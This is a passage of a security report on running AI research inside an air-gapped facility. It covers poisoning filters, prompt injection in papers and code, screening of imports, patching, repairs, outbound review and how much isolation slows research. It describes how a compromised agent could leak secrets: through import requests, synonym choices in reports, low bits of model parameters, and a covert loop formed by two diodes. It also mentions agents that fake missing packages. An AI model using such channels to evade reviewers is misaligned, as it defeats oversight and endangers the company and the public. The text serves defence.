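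A filter for poisoned documents has to be very accurate. Suppose, following Souly and colleagues, that 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are enough to poison a model. To let only 100 through, the filter has to catch 90% of them if an attacker publishes 1,000, and 99.9% if the attacker publishes 100,000. Writing more documents takes the attacker little effort, especially with a language model.

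Open-weight models are even harder to check. The facility would import hundreds of them, each trained on data that nobody at the company has screened. A scanner can confirm that a model file contains only numbers and no code, but nobody can read the numbers well enough to rule out a backdoor. If agents use a backdoored model to grade experiments or write training data, the backdoor could affect the company's own models too.

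### Instructions hidden in papers and code

Prompt injection works on a finished model, unlike a backdoor, which has to go in before training. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions to give them positive reviews. Some used white text on a white page, which a person would not see but a program extracting the words would pick up.

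An attacker could do the same to a research agent, for instance by adding a code comment that instructs it to report that the new method failed. The agent could then repeat the instruction in its notes, where other agents would read it. The library makes this worse because thousands of agents may consult the same popular paper.

The sealed boundary still limits what these instructions can achieve. On a connected network, prompt injection usually aims to make an agent send private data to the attacker, which an agent behind the air gap could not do directly. But a misled agent could leak a secret through its import requests, so the company has to treat those requests as suspect even if it trusts its own models.

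Screening software can catch crude attempts to plant instructions for agents. It can find hidden text by reading the words in an image of each page and checking for words that appear only in the file. It can also remove comments from programs before agents read them, although the agents then lose useful explanations. Neither method helps if the instruction is visible and reads like ordinary advice. "This library gives wrong results on small models, so skip them" might be an attack or a helpful warning, and the agent would have to test the library on small models to find out.

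### How the SL5 draft would screen imports

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires automated screening of anything a model might take in, including training data, test questions, prompts, code, settings files, images, audio and video. The screening takes place in a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems, and looks for poisoning, jailbreaks and inputs crafted to make a model misjudge them. The company sets its own thresholds, with stricter ones for high-risk material such as training data and the code that runs its infrastructure.

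Data that passes may enter. If the software flags an item, hits an error or gives an inconclusive result, the item goes into quarantine, where people review either everything or a sample large enough to show how well the detectors work. The company keeps examples of the attacks it finds to study them and improve the detectors. It records which version of the detector checked each item, and rescans old data when the detectors improve significantly.

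The reviewers' workload depends mostly on false alarms. A full web crawl has 2.14 billion pages. If the software wrongly flagged one page in a thousand, people would have 2.14 million pages to review each month. At one minute per page, that would take about 300 reviewers, each working 120 hours a month. A company can review a small sample of the flagged pages and throw the rest away, because losing 0.1% of a crawl hardly matters. It can't throw away flagged packages this way, since one missing package may stop an experiment.

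The company's frontier model would probably be the best at spotting a subtle attack, but installing it in the staging area would put a copy of its weights next to unscreened files that may contain malware. A sensible compromise is to screen the files with a weaker model in the staging area, then again with the frontier model inside the sealed network, before agents or training runs can use them. The second check can protect the models, but it comes too late to stop malware that takes over the machine storing the files.

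Rescanning can reveal poisoned data after a model has already trained on it. Deleting the file does not remove a backdoor the model has learned, so the company would have to identify which models used the file and which other models learned from those, then decide whether to retrain them all. Recording which models used which files and models from the start is much easier than reconstructing this history later. Further training on clean data might remove the backdoor, but the evidence from small models is too mixed to rely on.

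Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's detectors are insufficient against a sophisticated adversary. They want companies to invest in better ones but aren't sure that the necessary breakthroughs will come. A facility built to their draft would therefore protect the weights well against theft but would have no reliable defence against a state that had carefully prepared poisoned data.

### Remedies and what they miss

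A company can make attacks harder by waiting before it imports a new package. The malicious versions of Nx, chalk and LiteLLM were all public for only a few hours, so a seven-day wait would have kept them out. But it would also increase the average import delay in the earlier example from 18 hours to nearly eight days, which is a serious problem for agents testing a paper published last week. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and an attacker could disguise malware as an urgent fix.

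A waiting period doesn't help against a patient attacker. In 2024, an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on most Linux systems, because it made logins about half a second slower. A contributor had spent more than two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding it, and the first infected version had been public for about five weeks. fast16 went unexplained for two decades. A company could make waiting less disruptive by letting agents use new packages immediately on a few tightly confined machines, then accepting the results only after repeating the run when the waiting period ends.

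Reproducible builds help detect compiled programs that don't match their published source code. Several independent groups compile the same source with the same tools. If they all get an identical file, an attacker could only have altered the program by tampering with all their machines or with the source itself. The method doesn't detect malicious code in the source. It also takes work to set up, because compilers often add dates or file locations that differ between machines. Outsiders can't use it to check Nvidia's closed libraries, which they can't rebuild.

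Provenance records, such as the attestations that came with 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025, can show which repository and build system produced a file. They would expose an attacker who uploads a package from a personal computer with a stolen key, if the real developer normally publishes these records and the company requires them. A record doesn't show whether the developer is honest, and an attacker who takes over the developer's build system can get a valid one. For web pages, provenance may mean only an address and a date, which does little to distinguish a poisoned technical note from a real one.

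AI can review far more software than people can. An AI reviewer can read every new file on PyPI each day and compare each package with its last version, so it can flag a calculator that starts reading passwords. But attackers can use similar models to test their work. If a reviewer catches 99% of malicious packages, an attacker who privately tests 100 disguises has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming each has an independent 1% chance. The company can make this testing less useful by keeping its reviewing model and instructions secret and by using several unrelated models. The code may also contain instructions to the reviewer, so the review should run on a machine where a misled model can do nothing except give a wrong verdict.

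Machine-checked proofs, like those in RAND's design for inference facilities, offer much stronger assurance about a narrower question. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 experts from industry, government and research ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the field's priorities, and research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for this.

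Proofs would be most useful for the small programs that every import passes through, such as the one that unpacks files in the staging area. Proving that this program can never run anything from the file it is reading would rule out a whole class of attacks. Proving the same about PyTorch and the libraries underneath it would be a vastly larger job. A proof also covers only what the engineers specified. Nobody has a formal definition of a poisoned document, so a checker can't prove that the training data contains none.

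The company could also look for the effects of sabotage by repeating important experiments on a separate cluster, with a different operating system, older packages and no network link to the main one. In the earlier example, a thousand small training runs a day kept about 22,500 chips busy. About 225 more chips, or 1% of that number, would allow ten repeat runs a day, enough to check the results the company most wants to build on. The victims of fast16 would probably have found the errors in their calculations if they had checked them this way. The check fails if both clusters use the same poisoned dataset or grade results with the same backdoored model, so at least some of the repeat runs should use data from another source.

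## Patches, repairs and results: the traffic that continues after setup

A facility with full mirrors and a screened daily delivery still needs regular attention. Licences expire, chips break, and people keep finding flaws in software the facility already runs. The company also has to send its results out of the facility.

### Services that assume a connection

Some software checks for a licence whenever a machine starts. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines can get its licence from an Nvidia licence server that customers run on their own site. To register the server, staff copy its ID, name and description from a screen inside the air gap and type them into Nvidia's website. This sends information out, but it happens only once and a person can read all of it. Staff then download a licence file that lasts three years, carry it in and install it.

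Other licences need attention more often. Nvidia's free licence for Base Command Manager, its cluster management software, lasts one year, and customers have to request each renewal. Updates can also break licensing. Version 18 of the GPU-sharing software needs a recent licence server, so machines may fail to get a licence if staff install it before updating the server.

A company can find many of these dependencies before it loads any secrets. It could run the whole system for a month with the outside cable unplugged, then set the clocks on some test machines forward four years to see what expires. *Air-Gapped Deployment (End-to-End)*, Nvidia's checklist for one of its software packages, tells users to keep the company's online services disabled and never to rely on downloading container images at start-up.

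Hardware attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and runs the right firmware, is harder to do offline. The chip measures its firmware and signs the measurement, and a verifier compares it with the manufacturer's reference values. The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate, for instance because somebody stole a key. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerators in a weight enclave to authenticate one another before they exchange data, so a failed check could stop a training run.

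Even the "local" version of Nvidia's attestation check uses the company's online services for both reference values and revocation status, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. The online service also lets Nvidia collect the customer's IP address and the unique identity of each GPU, so anyone who broke into those records could count a company's chips.

Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a substitute called Trust Outpost, which stores the reference values and revocation answers on the customer's site. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. Trust Outpost covers only the GPUs. Intel describes a separate online verifier for its processors, so the company would need a second substitute for that verifier. New firmware needs new reference values, which should arrive in the same delivery.

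Revocation answers can also come in through the diode. RFC Editor's *RFC 9919*, an internet standard for busy networks, lets servers prepare answers in advance and clients store them. The sample query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* saves the answer to a file, which staff outside could add to the daily delivery. But Nvidia's *OCSP Client* keeps a stored answer only until the next update is due. If the diode is down for longer than that, the checks have no stored answer to use, and the company must decide beforehand whether its machines should stop or carry on.

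A stored answer can't prove that it is the latest one. Another standard from the RFC Editor warns that an old answer can make a revoked certificate look valid until the answer expires. To prevent this, the client can send a random number with its request, which the server includes in its signed reply. Behind an air gap, the number would have to leave the facility, so this protection has no offline substitute. The company can probably do without it, because an attacker would need both a stolen key and a fake chip inside the building before the old answer expired.

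Online services also change after a facility opens. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. Any program outside the boundary that had been collecting responses from these services without a key would have needed an update by that date.

Machines need accurate clocks to check whether certificates have expired and to put their log entries in order. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten minutes a year. Nvidia's guide for disconnected clusters includes a time server. This server could use an atomic clock inside the facility or satellite signals, which travel in only one direction. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices in hardened areas, so the antenna would have to be outside, and the time could come in through a small data diode. Attackers can fake satellite signals, so the server should ignore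 any sudden jump that the atomic clock doesn't confirm.

Vendors often collect telemetry, meaning automatic reports on how their equipment is running. The company can keep this data inside. Guo and Tomlinson describe how a small management processor in each server records temperature, power use and fan speed. A company with 100,000 chips would have enough of this data to spot most patterns itself. It would lose early warning of faults that other customers meet first, unless the vendor publishes them in bulletins that staff can import.

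Remote support is the hardest of these services to replace. Nvidia's top support tier promises a response to the most severe faults within an hour, by web or phone. But the SL5 draft bans microphones and cameras in hardened areas, so staff would have to walk out, describe the fault from notes and walk back. They could not simply send the vendor their logs, because these might reveal what the machine was doing. The company could keep a few identical machines outside, reproduce the fault there with a public model, and let the vendor connect to those. If the fault appears only across thousands of chips or only with secret code, this won't work and the vendor's engineer has to come in.

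### When to install a patch

Nvidia's DGX servers normally get most of their updates from the company over the internet. For isolated sites, Nvidia's *Installing on “Air-Gapped” Systems* describes how to mirror eight software repositories on a connected machine and copy them across. The process is much like mirroring research packages, but it is harder to decide how quickly to install each patch.

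AI tools now help people find flaws quickly, and attackers use them too. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack has fallen sharply since 2018. As people find more flaws, staff also have more patches to test. If 60 relevant patches arrived each day and staff could test only 50, the backlog would grow by 300 a month.

Some patches can wait, because a flaw that attackers can exploit only from the internet does little harm on an isolated network. But isolation doesn't protect against a bribed employee, a doctored package or a misbehaving agent that is already inside. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously. A flaw that lets a program escape from the confined machines is urgent, because agents run unreviewed code on them. Flaws in the software that unpacks incoming files are urgent too,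 because outsiders can choose what those files contain.

The research library makes slow patching more dangerous. A public description of a flaw could arrive with the next day's web pages, and any agent could read it while the patch waited for the monthly cycle. Capable agents may not need the description, since OpenAI's test agents found flaws on their own in the services around them.

Suppose ten serious flaws a month affect the facility. If patches are imported monthly, each one waits an average of 15 days for the next import and perhaps five more for testing, so the facility would have about seven known, unpatched flaws at any time. If each patch instead came through an emergency import that took 24 hours, the average would fall to about 0.3.

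Importing patches within a day leaves little time to notice that one is faulty or malicious. Staff can reduce this risk by installing each patch on 1% of the machines first and watching them for a few hours. More frequent patching also means more restarts. If a server takes half an hour to restart, monthly patching takes up 0.07% of its working time and daily patching about 2%. A large training run may also have to save its progress and stop for each restart.

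A company could reserve the 24-hour route for flaws that let code escape confinement or that affect the import systems or the inner boundary, and patch the rest in the monthly cycle. If the patch for an urgent flaw isn't ready, the company can pause the experiments that expose it. The signing rules will make patching slowest in the weight enclaves, even though those enclaves hold the most valuable files.

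### Replacing broken parts

Guo and Tomlinson warn that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, but they give no failure rates. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which is about six hardware faults a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 37 a day, or one every 39 minutes.

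Newer chips may be more or less reliable, and not every fault needs a new part. A restart clears some, and certain Nvidia GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel in place. But Meta counted only faults that interrupted the run, so a broken backup fan would not appear in its figures. If between a third and all of the 37 daily faults needed a new part, the cluster would use 12 to 37 parts a day, or up to about 1,100 a month.

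Replacement parts can arrive in one monthly delivery, as long as the facility keeps spares in case many fail at once. A monthly delivery also gives staff time to inspect the parts, for which Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Firmware needs particular care, because Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Staff should load a known firmware version onto each new part in the staging area and, where the part supports it, use attestation to check the firmware.

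Technicians have to be on site every day. If each repair takes two people an hour, 37 repairs a day take 74 person-hours, which is enough work for about 12 technicians who each spend six hours a day on repairs. Under the SL5 draft's escort rule, an outside technician would keep cleared staff from other work, so it makes more sense for the company to train and clear its own technicians. The company would then need vendor engineers only for unusual faults.

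Software can keep a training run going while a broken machine waits for repair. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique in which the working machines redo only the part of the calculation that was lost. But the broken machine's chips are idle until it is repaired. If every fault takes a server with eight chips out of use and repairs take a week, about 2,100 chips will be idle at any time, or 2% of the cluster. Repairs within a day would cut this to 0.3%.

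Failed disks should never leave the facility. A disk that no longer works in a server may still be readable in a laboratory, and one 20 TB disk can hold ten copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights. Encryption helps only while the keys stay secret. Erasing is unreliable because a broken disk may ignore the command, and ordinary erasing can miss spare areas on flash drives. Staff should therefore shred failed disks inside the boundary. Vendors often want a faulty part back before they replace it under warranty, so the company needs a contract that lets it keep the disks.

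Keeping every failed accelerator would cost much more. Losing the warranty on 12 chips a day, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost about $130 million a year. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the board also has permanent memory for firmware, and chips in the enclaves hold cryptographic keys. The company might reasonably destroy boards from the enclaves and return those from the experiment cluster after removing or overwriting their permanent memory.

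### What has to come out

A research facility is useless if nothing ever leaves it. The sizes and frequencies below are rough assumptions.

| Output | Size | How often | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | 10 to 100 KB | Weekly | Human review, then a new disk |
| Code for products | A few megabytes | Weekly | Human review and testing, then a new disk |
| Smaller models for deployment | 16 GB for 8 billion parameters | Monthly | Approval by two people, then an encrypted disk |
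| A frontier model for public release | 2 TB for a trillion parameters | A few times a year | Approval by two people, then encrypted disks |
| Safety reports | 10 to 100 KB | Monthly | Human review, then a new disk |
| Safety alerts | A few bits | At any time | One-way device |

The SL5 draft sets no procedure for these releases, though some of its rules would apply. Thiergart and colleagues want two people, including at least one specially cleared custodian, to authorise important operations on protected weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into service, partly to stop staff from deploying the wrong one by accident.

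Reviewers can catch mistakes and obvious secrets, but they can easily miss a hidden message. Suppose an agent writes a 3,000-word report and chooses between two synonyms once every ten words. Each choice can carry one bit, for a total of 300 bits per report. Sending the 10 KB note on a training method from the earlier example would take about 267 reports. An unrelated model could rewrite each report before release, which would destroy most such messages. Shorter reports also help. For data leaving an enclave, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning and combining results, and both measures would also work at the outer boundary.

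Models can hide far more data. A compromised program that changed only the last binary digit of every parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model could hide 1 GB, enough for the code and results of many experiments. The model would probably work almost as well as before, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change. A separate, trusted machine could remove this hiding place by replacing those digits with random ones just before release. However, a model can also memorise text during training, and nobody can fully check what it has learned.

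An outbound diode with an automatic checker would be faster than human review and would avoid reviewer fatigue. But it would always be open, and an attacker inside could try thousands of ways to disguise data until one got through. With human review, each attempt is slow and may alert somebody. The delay hardly matters for a research paper or a new product, so disks reviewed by a person are the better choice for those.

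Alerts can't wait for a reviewer. If an agent tries to copy the weights at night, the staff on duty may need outside help, and if the staff are involved, someone outside has to know. An outbound diode could send one of 16 fixed codes every hour, including one that means "all is well". Because the codes go out on a fixed schedule, their timing reveals nothing, and a missing code is an alarm. An attacker who controlled the sender could leak at most four bits an hour, or 96 bits a day, so the 10 KB note would take more than two years to send.

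### Two one-way devices can make a two-way link

The company would now have one diode pointing in and another pointing out, and together they can form a two-way connection even when each works as intended. If the computer that receives the alerts can also influence what the inbound diode sends, a program inside can send a request out and get an answer back. The inbound diode can carry terabytes a day, so even a very slow outbound path would be useful to an attacker.

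Suppose an attacker has malware inside the network but doesn't know which machine holds a valuable file. If the malware can't send anything out, it has to follow a plan made in advance. An outbound signal lets it report which half of the network looks promising, and the attacker can then send new instructions in a software package. Each one-bit answer halves the possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to find one machine among a million. At four bits an hour, the malware could send 20 answers in five hours, so the length of the search would depend mainly on how quickly the attacker's replies arrived.

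Separating the two diodes makes this much harder. They should be in different rooms, with different staff and separate computers on the outside. The alert receiver should only display the code to a person and have no connection to the internet or to the system that prepares deliveries. Links between the two paths are easy to overlook. For example, Guo and Tomlinson explain that a server's management processor has its own network and works independently of the operating system. If the servers on both sides of the diodes shared a management network, software could bypass the diodes.

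Delaying and reviewing transfers helps with all traffic except alerts. If staff hold each outgoing disk for a day and each incoming delivery for another, an attacker gets at most about 180 exchanges a year, compared with many thousands a second on an ordinary network. Reviewers should ask why each outgoing file needs to leave, and the people who choose what to import should not follow instructions in those files.

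The agents' import requests can't follow that last rule, because their purpose is to influence what comes in. They create a two-way exchange even though a person carries them out. Besides requesting in bulk, the company can limit how many requests leave each day, but some will then wait longer.

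## How much isolation slows the research

When a research agent behind an air gap needs something that isn't in the stored copies, it has to wait for staff to import it. How much this slows the research depends on how often it happens, how long the import takes and what the agent does in the meantime.

### A simple model of waiting

If a task takes T hours and has probability p of needing a missing item that takes d hours to import, the average wait is pd hours per task and the expected slowdown is pd/T. With an eight-hour task, a 72-hour import delay and a 2% chance of needing a missing item, the expected slowdown is 0.02 × 72 / 8, or 18%. If better stocking cuts that chance to 0.2%, the slowdown falls to 1.8%.

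These averages combine very uneven delays. At 2%, one task in 50 takes 80 hours instead of eight, and the rest finish on time.

Longer tasks are delayed too, because they usually need more items. A 2% chance of a missing item per eight-hour task means one missing item for every 400 hours of work. If that rate holds, an eight-day task has about a 38% chance of running into at least one, and the average slowdown is still 18%.

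The same import delay takes up a larger share of a faster agent's time. If an agent could do the eight-hour task in 48 minutes, it would lose 18% of its time even if only 0.2% of its tasks needed something imported. A company that makes its agents ten times faster therefore has to cut either the delay or the number of gaps by a factor of ten to keep the percentage of time lost the same.

A few very slow imports can account for most of the average delay. Suppose staff import 90% of items in a day, but the other 10%, such as datasets that need a licence, take 30 days. The average is then about 94 hours, and the slow items account for 77% of the waiting, which a faster diode would not shorten.

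Holding back new packages as a precaution against malware raises both p and d. Suppose that for each of the past eight days, one task in 1,000 needs a package released on that day. With an 18-hour import cycle, the slowdown on eight-hour tasks is under 0.1%. Adding a seven-day hold raises it to about 9%. More packages are on hold at any time and each stays on hold for longer, so the expected wait per task grows with the square of the total delay.

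### What agents do while they wait

While an agent waits for an item, it can save its files and notes, start another task and come back when the item arrives. If switching takes half an hour of work each time, the loss at p = 2% falls from 18% to about 0.13%, provided there is always another task worth doing.

AI companies already work in a way that makes delays from isolation easy to tolerate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. A researcher running four agents can supervise the other three while one waits for a dataset.

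However, the other work does not help the delayed project. A project of 50 eight-hour tasks done in sequence has a 64% chance of needing at least one missing item, and on average it still takes 18% longer.

Isolation can slow a project far more if the project runs tasks in parallel and needs all the results before it can continue. Suppose 20 agents each test a variation of a training method, and the next stage depends on comparing all 20. The chance that at least one agent needs a missing item is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the missing items arrive together, a stage that would otherwise take eight hours takes about 32 hours on average.

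| How the work runs | Cost at p = 2% | Cost at p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One agent waits idle | 18% more time | 1.8% more time |
| The agent switches to other tasks | 0.13% of total output | 0.01% of total output |
| A project with tasks in sequence | 18% longer | 1.8% longer |
| A project with stages of 20 parallel tasks | About 300% longer | About 35% longer |

The company could avoid much of the last delay by going ahead with 19 results and adding the twentieth later. It could also have agents check for everything they need before they start, so that the request goes out on the first morning. Checking first also prevents a common delay in which an agent waits three days for a package, installs it, and finds it needs another.

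Switching tasks also requires some organisation. With 1,000 agents working around the clock on eight-hour tasks, 60 tasks a day would need an import at p = 2%, and about 180 would be on hold at any time. Each task on hold should release its chips, or the delay will waste computing as well as time.

Some models handle waiting better than others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents long engineering tasks and recorded how they used their time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ran slow commands in the background and kept working. At the longer time limits, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Those waits were for programs inside a single task, but they suggest that the company should have its own scheduler assign new work rather than rely on the agents to find it.

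An agent's deadline can also affect the quality of its work. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher, even though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. Opus apparently planned its work around the limit. If the clock keeps running during an import, an agent like this may rush the task when it resumes, so the limit should count only the time when the agent can work.

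### What a company can measure now

A company can get T from its own records. The time limits in OWE-Bench range from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8, so 8 hours is a reasonable figure for a substantial piece of engineering. Some research takes much longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes runs of up to 8 days, each using 8 Nvidia H200 chips.

To estimate p, the company could log everything its agents fetch on a connected network and check how much of it a planned mirror would have held. This would probably overstate the problem, since agents fetch many things they don't need. The company could get a better estimate by assigning a random 10% of tasks to an environment with only the stored copies and counting how often the agents get stuck. It can measure d by carrying out real imports with real reviewers, including at weekends.

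The random test would also detect a slowdown that the simple model leaves out. An agent may finish on time with a worse search engine or an older library and never realise that a useful page was missing. If these substitutes lengthen every task by a fraction q, the total slowdown is pd/T + q. Once waiting adds only 1.8%, a q of 3% is the larger problem, and it would not show up in the request queue.

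No company appears to have published these numbers for its research agents, so the 2% and 0.2% are only illustrations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

The true value of p must vary a great deal between kinds of research. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents tried to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needed to reach a target score. They could change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), the schedules, the starting values and a few other settings. Two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. In a later, larger set of runs,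 Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

Research like this could run for weeks behind an air gap with hardly any imports, because the code, the data and the target are all there at the start. An agent that has to reproduce every interesting paper from the past week would find that it lacked something it needed much more often.

### Agents with and without web search

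OWE-Bench most directly compares the same agents with and without the web. Its 26 tasks include speeding up a database, training a small language model to play chess and locating a series of earthquakes. Cole and colleagues ran five models on every task, eight times with web search and eight times without.

Search made almost no difference, raising the average score by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018) on a scale where 1 is an estimate of the best attainable performance. Doubling the time limit from half to full length mattered much more, raising Opus 5.5's score by 0.10 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.04 on a closely related scale.

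One possible explanation is that the agents searched in only 13% of the runs where they could. Cole and colleagues tested this on five of the tasks by telling Opus and Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. The agents then searched in 79 of 80 runs, but on average they scored the same as agents given a similar instruction without web access. This second comparison is less precise, with an interval of ±0.035.

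This may be because the agents often named the right method before they searched for it, as the run records show. Of 180 ideas from the web that made it into a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without search. The most useful finds were small technical facts. One Opus agent, which had already planned a faster program for Nvidia's B300 chip, looked up the exact syntax of an instruction and had a working version nine minutes later. A library of manuals inside the air gap would supply that kind of fact just as well.

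The agents with search used a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, not the live web, so the experiment compared searching a stored copy with having no search. This makes it quite relevant to a sealed facility, but it can't show what agents lose without up-to-date pages.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of missing packages and data, because neither group could download packages, code, data or models, and each task came with the tools and files it needed. Cole and colleagues also chose tasks that still required a lot of engineering after the agent had adapted public work, which probably reduced the value of looking things up. The result is good evidence that an agent with the necessary tools and files can do hard engineering without searching the web, but it isn't evidence that p is low.

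However, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared search agents with 7 billion parameters and found that those trained on stored or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. Different teams built these agents, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. The agents' only job was also to find information, whereas an engineering agent looks things up only occasionally. A company that trains its models on stored pages should still check whether doing so makes them perform worse.

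### Epoch AI's offline invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and blocked their internet access. The agents had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

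Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The test had no comparison group with internet access, so it can't show how much the missing connection affected the results. The evaluators had to block the web because a connected agent could have downloaded the answer. The results from agents that already had the answer are more informative. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of the paper, scored highest but still did not fully match the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when given the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

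Agents with web access have run into similar trouble. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The evaluators explain in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they used unpublished papers so the agents couldn't find the results online. According to R&D World, the agents got six days, a $3,000 budget for using the models, GPU credits and open web access. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

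These tasks differ too much from Epoch AI's to compare the scores directly. But the agents clearly did poorly even with an open connection, as did Fable 5 with a copy of the right paper. For models of this generation, the quality of their research probably limits them more than the air gap does. That could change as the models improve, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes will spend a larger share of its time waiting.

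### What people lose on isolated networks

People have programmed on classified networks for decades, but there seems to be no public study that compares how fast the same programmers work on connected and isolated networks. Much of the lost time is presumably spent approving, scanning and logging each file, and the programmer may then discover that the file depends on another one.

New tools arrive slowly because somebody has to approve each one. The Pentagon, for example, spent months testing ChatGPT. A programmer who needs a new tool on a classified network may well wait longer for approval than for the transfer.

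One programmer with about six years' experience on a military air-gapped network considers the work annoying but doable. This is some evidence that people can adapt, though those who couldn't stand it presumably left.

Companies that sell transfer equipment or secure workspaces may claim that their products save a certain percentage of time. Buyers should ignore these figures unless the company explains how it got them. Even if transfers really were 80% faster, that figure would be little help in estimating the slowdown, because it doesn't account for how often people need a transfer or how much of the delay is approval.

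Experience with people is also an imperfect guide to how much isolation slows agents. Suppose the nearest connected computer is five minutes' walk from the secure room, and a programmer goes there six times a day to look something up. The walking takes an hour of an eight-hour day. An agent with a local search engine loses none of that time. But a person waiting three days for an import loses at most 24 working hours, while an agent that works day and night can lose 72.

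### The dispute over the cost

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to full security quickly if they decide they need it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, and Thiergart and colleagues give six months. The task force acknowledges that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive would take unprecedented coordination. It expects that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has automated much of AI research.

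Switching the software within six months looks possible, since OpenAI moved its frontier training onto stored pages in a few months, though with pauses and delays. Buildings and chips take much longer, so Thiergart and colleagues put the requirements with the longest lead times first. The later switch would then mostly involve moving work into existing facilities. Their plan keeps that switch possible, but it could still be very expensive for a company that had never tried working in isolation.

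Sceptics expect isolation to slow research more as connected tools improve. A programmer who gave up the internet twenty years ago lost a search engine and some forums. Today one might also lose an AI coding tool and a dozen other online services. To keep them, the company would need each supplier to agree to install its product inside the air gap, as well as staff and chips to run them all. A fixed import delay also sets back a fast agent more than a slow one, because the fast agent could have done more work in that time.

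The sceptics' argument is weaker for AI companies than for almost anyone else, because AI companies make the most important tool themselves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development cycle, from debugging training systems to running experiments. An AI company's sealed facility could run such a model without relying on another supplier, and could get a new one before any customer did. Researchers inside the air gap might therefore have better tools than people outside it, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

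An agent inside the boundary can remember much of the published literature, search a local library in seconds and write a small missing package overnight. Some people therefore expect agents to remove most of the delay that isolation used to cause, and the OWE-Bench results support this for looking things up. But agents can't reconstruct a dataset they have never seen, and some will fake a missing package if their instructions and tools don't prevent it.

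Both sides may be right about different parts of the slowdown. Capable agents reduce p, because they can do without more things, and probably q as well. They also reduce T, which makes every remaining wait longer relative to the task. If a new model halves the number of missing items and does each task in a quarter of the time, the percentage slowdown from waiting doubles. A company would have to keep improving its imports to hold that percentage steady, although it would still get far more research done than before.

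### Competition and rehearsal

Even a modest slowdown matters to a company in a race. Research that takes a connected rival a year takes the sealed company about 66 days longer at an 18% slowdown, and a little under a week longer at 1.8%.

A company can weigh this delay against the lead it might lose to theft. Suppose it is 180 days ahead of its nearest rival, and a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead. An air gap that delays research by 66 days in a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft that year by at least 37 percentage points. If the delay is 6.6 days, a reduction of about 4 points is enough. Good stocking and fast imports therefore make strong security much easier to justify.

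This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If a hostile state stole a dangerous model, the public would suffer much of the harm, so a company that considers only its own lead will tend to choose too little security. It may also be unwilling to isolate its research first, since it would fall behind rivals that stay connected. If all the leading companies isolated their research together, their relative positions would change much less, though companies or countries that refused to join would still gain ground.

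The first company to seal its network would lose less work if it rehearsed early. Suppose 20% of tasks need a missing item on the day of sealing, and staff halve that share each month by adding missing items. If tasks take eight hours, a missing item delays a task by 72 hours and agents sit idle while they wait, the company would lose about 54 days' worth of work in the first six months. If three months of rehearsal had already cut the share to 2.5%, it would lose about 12 days' worth.

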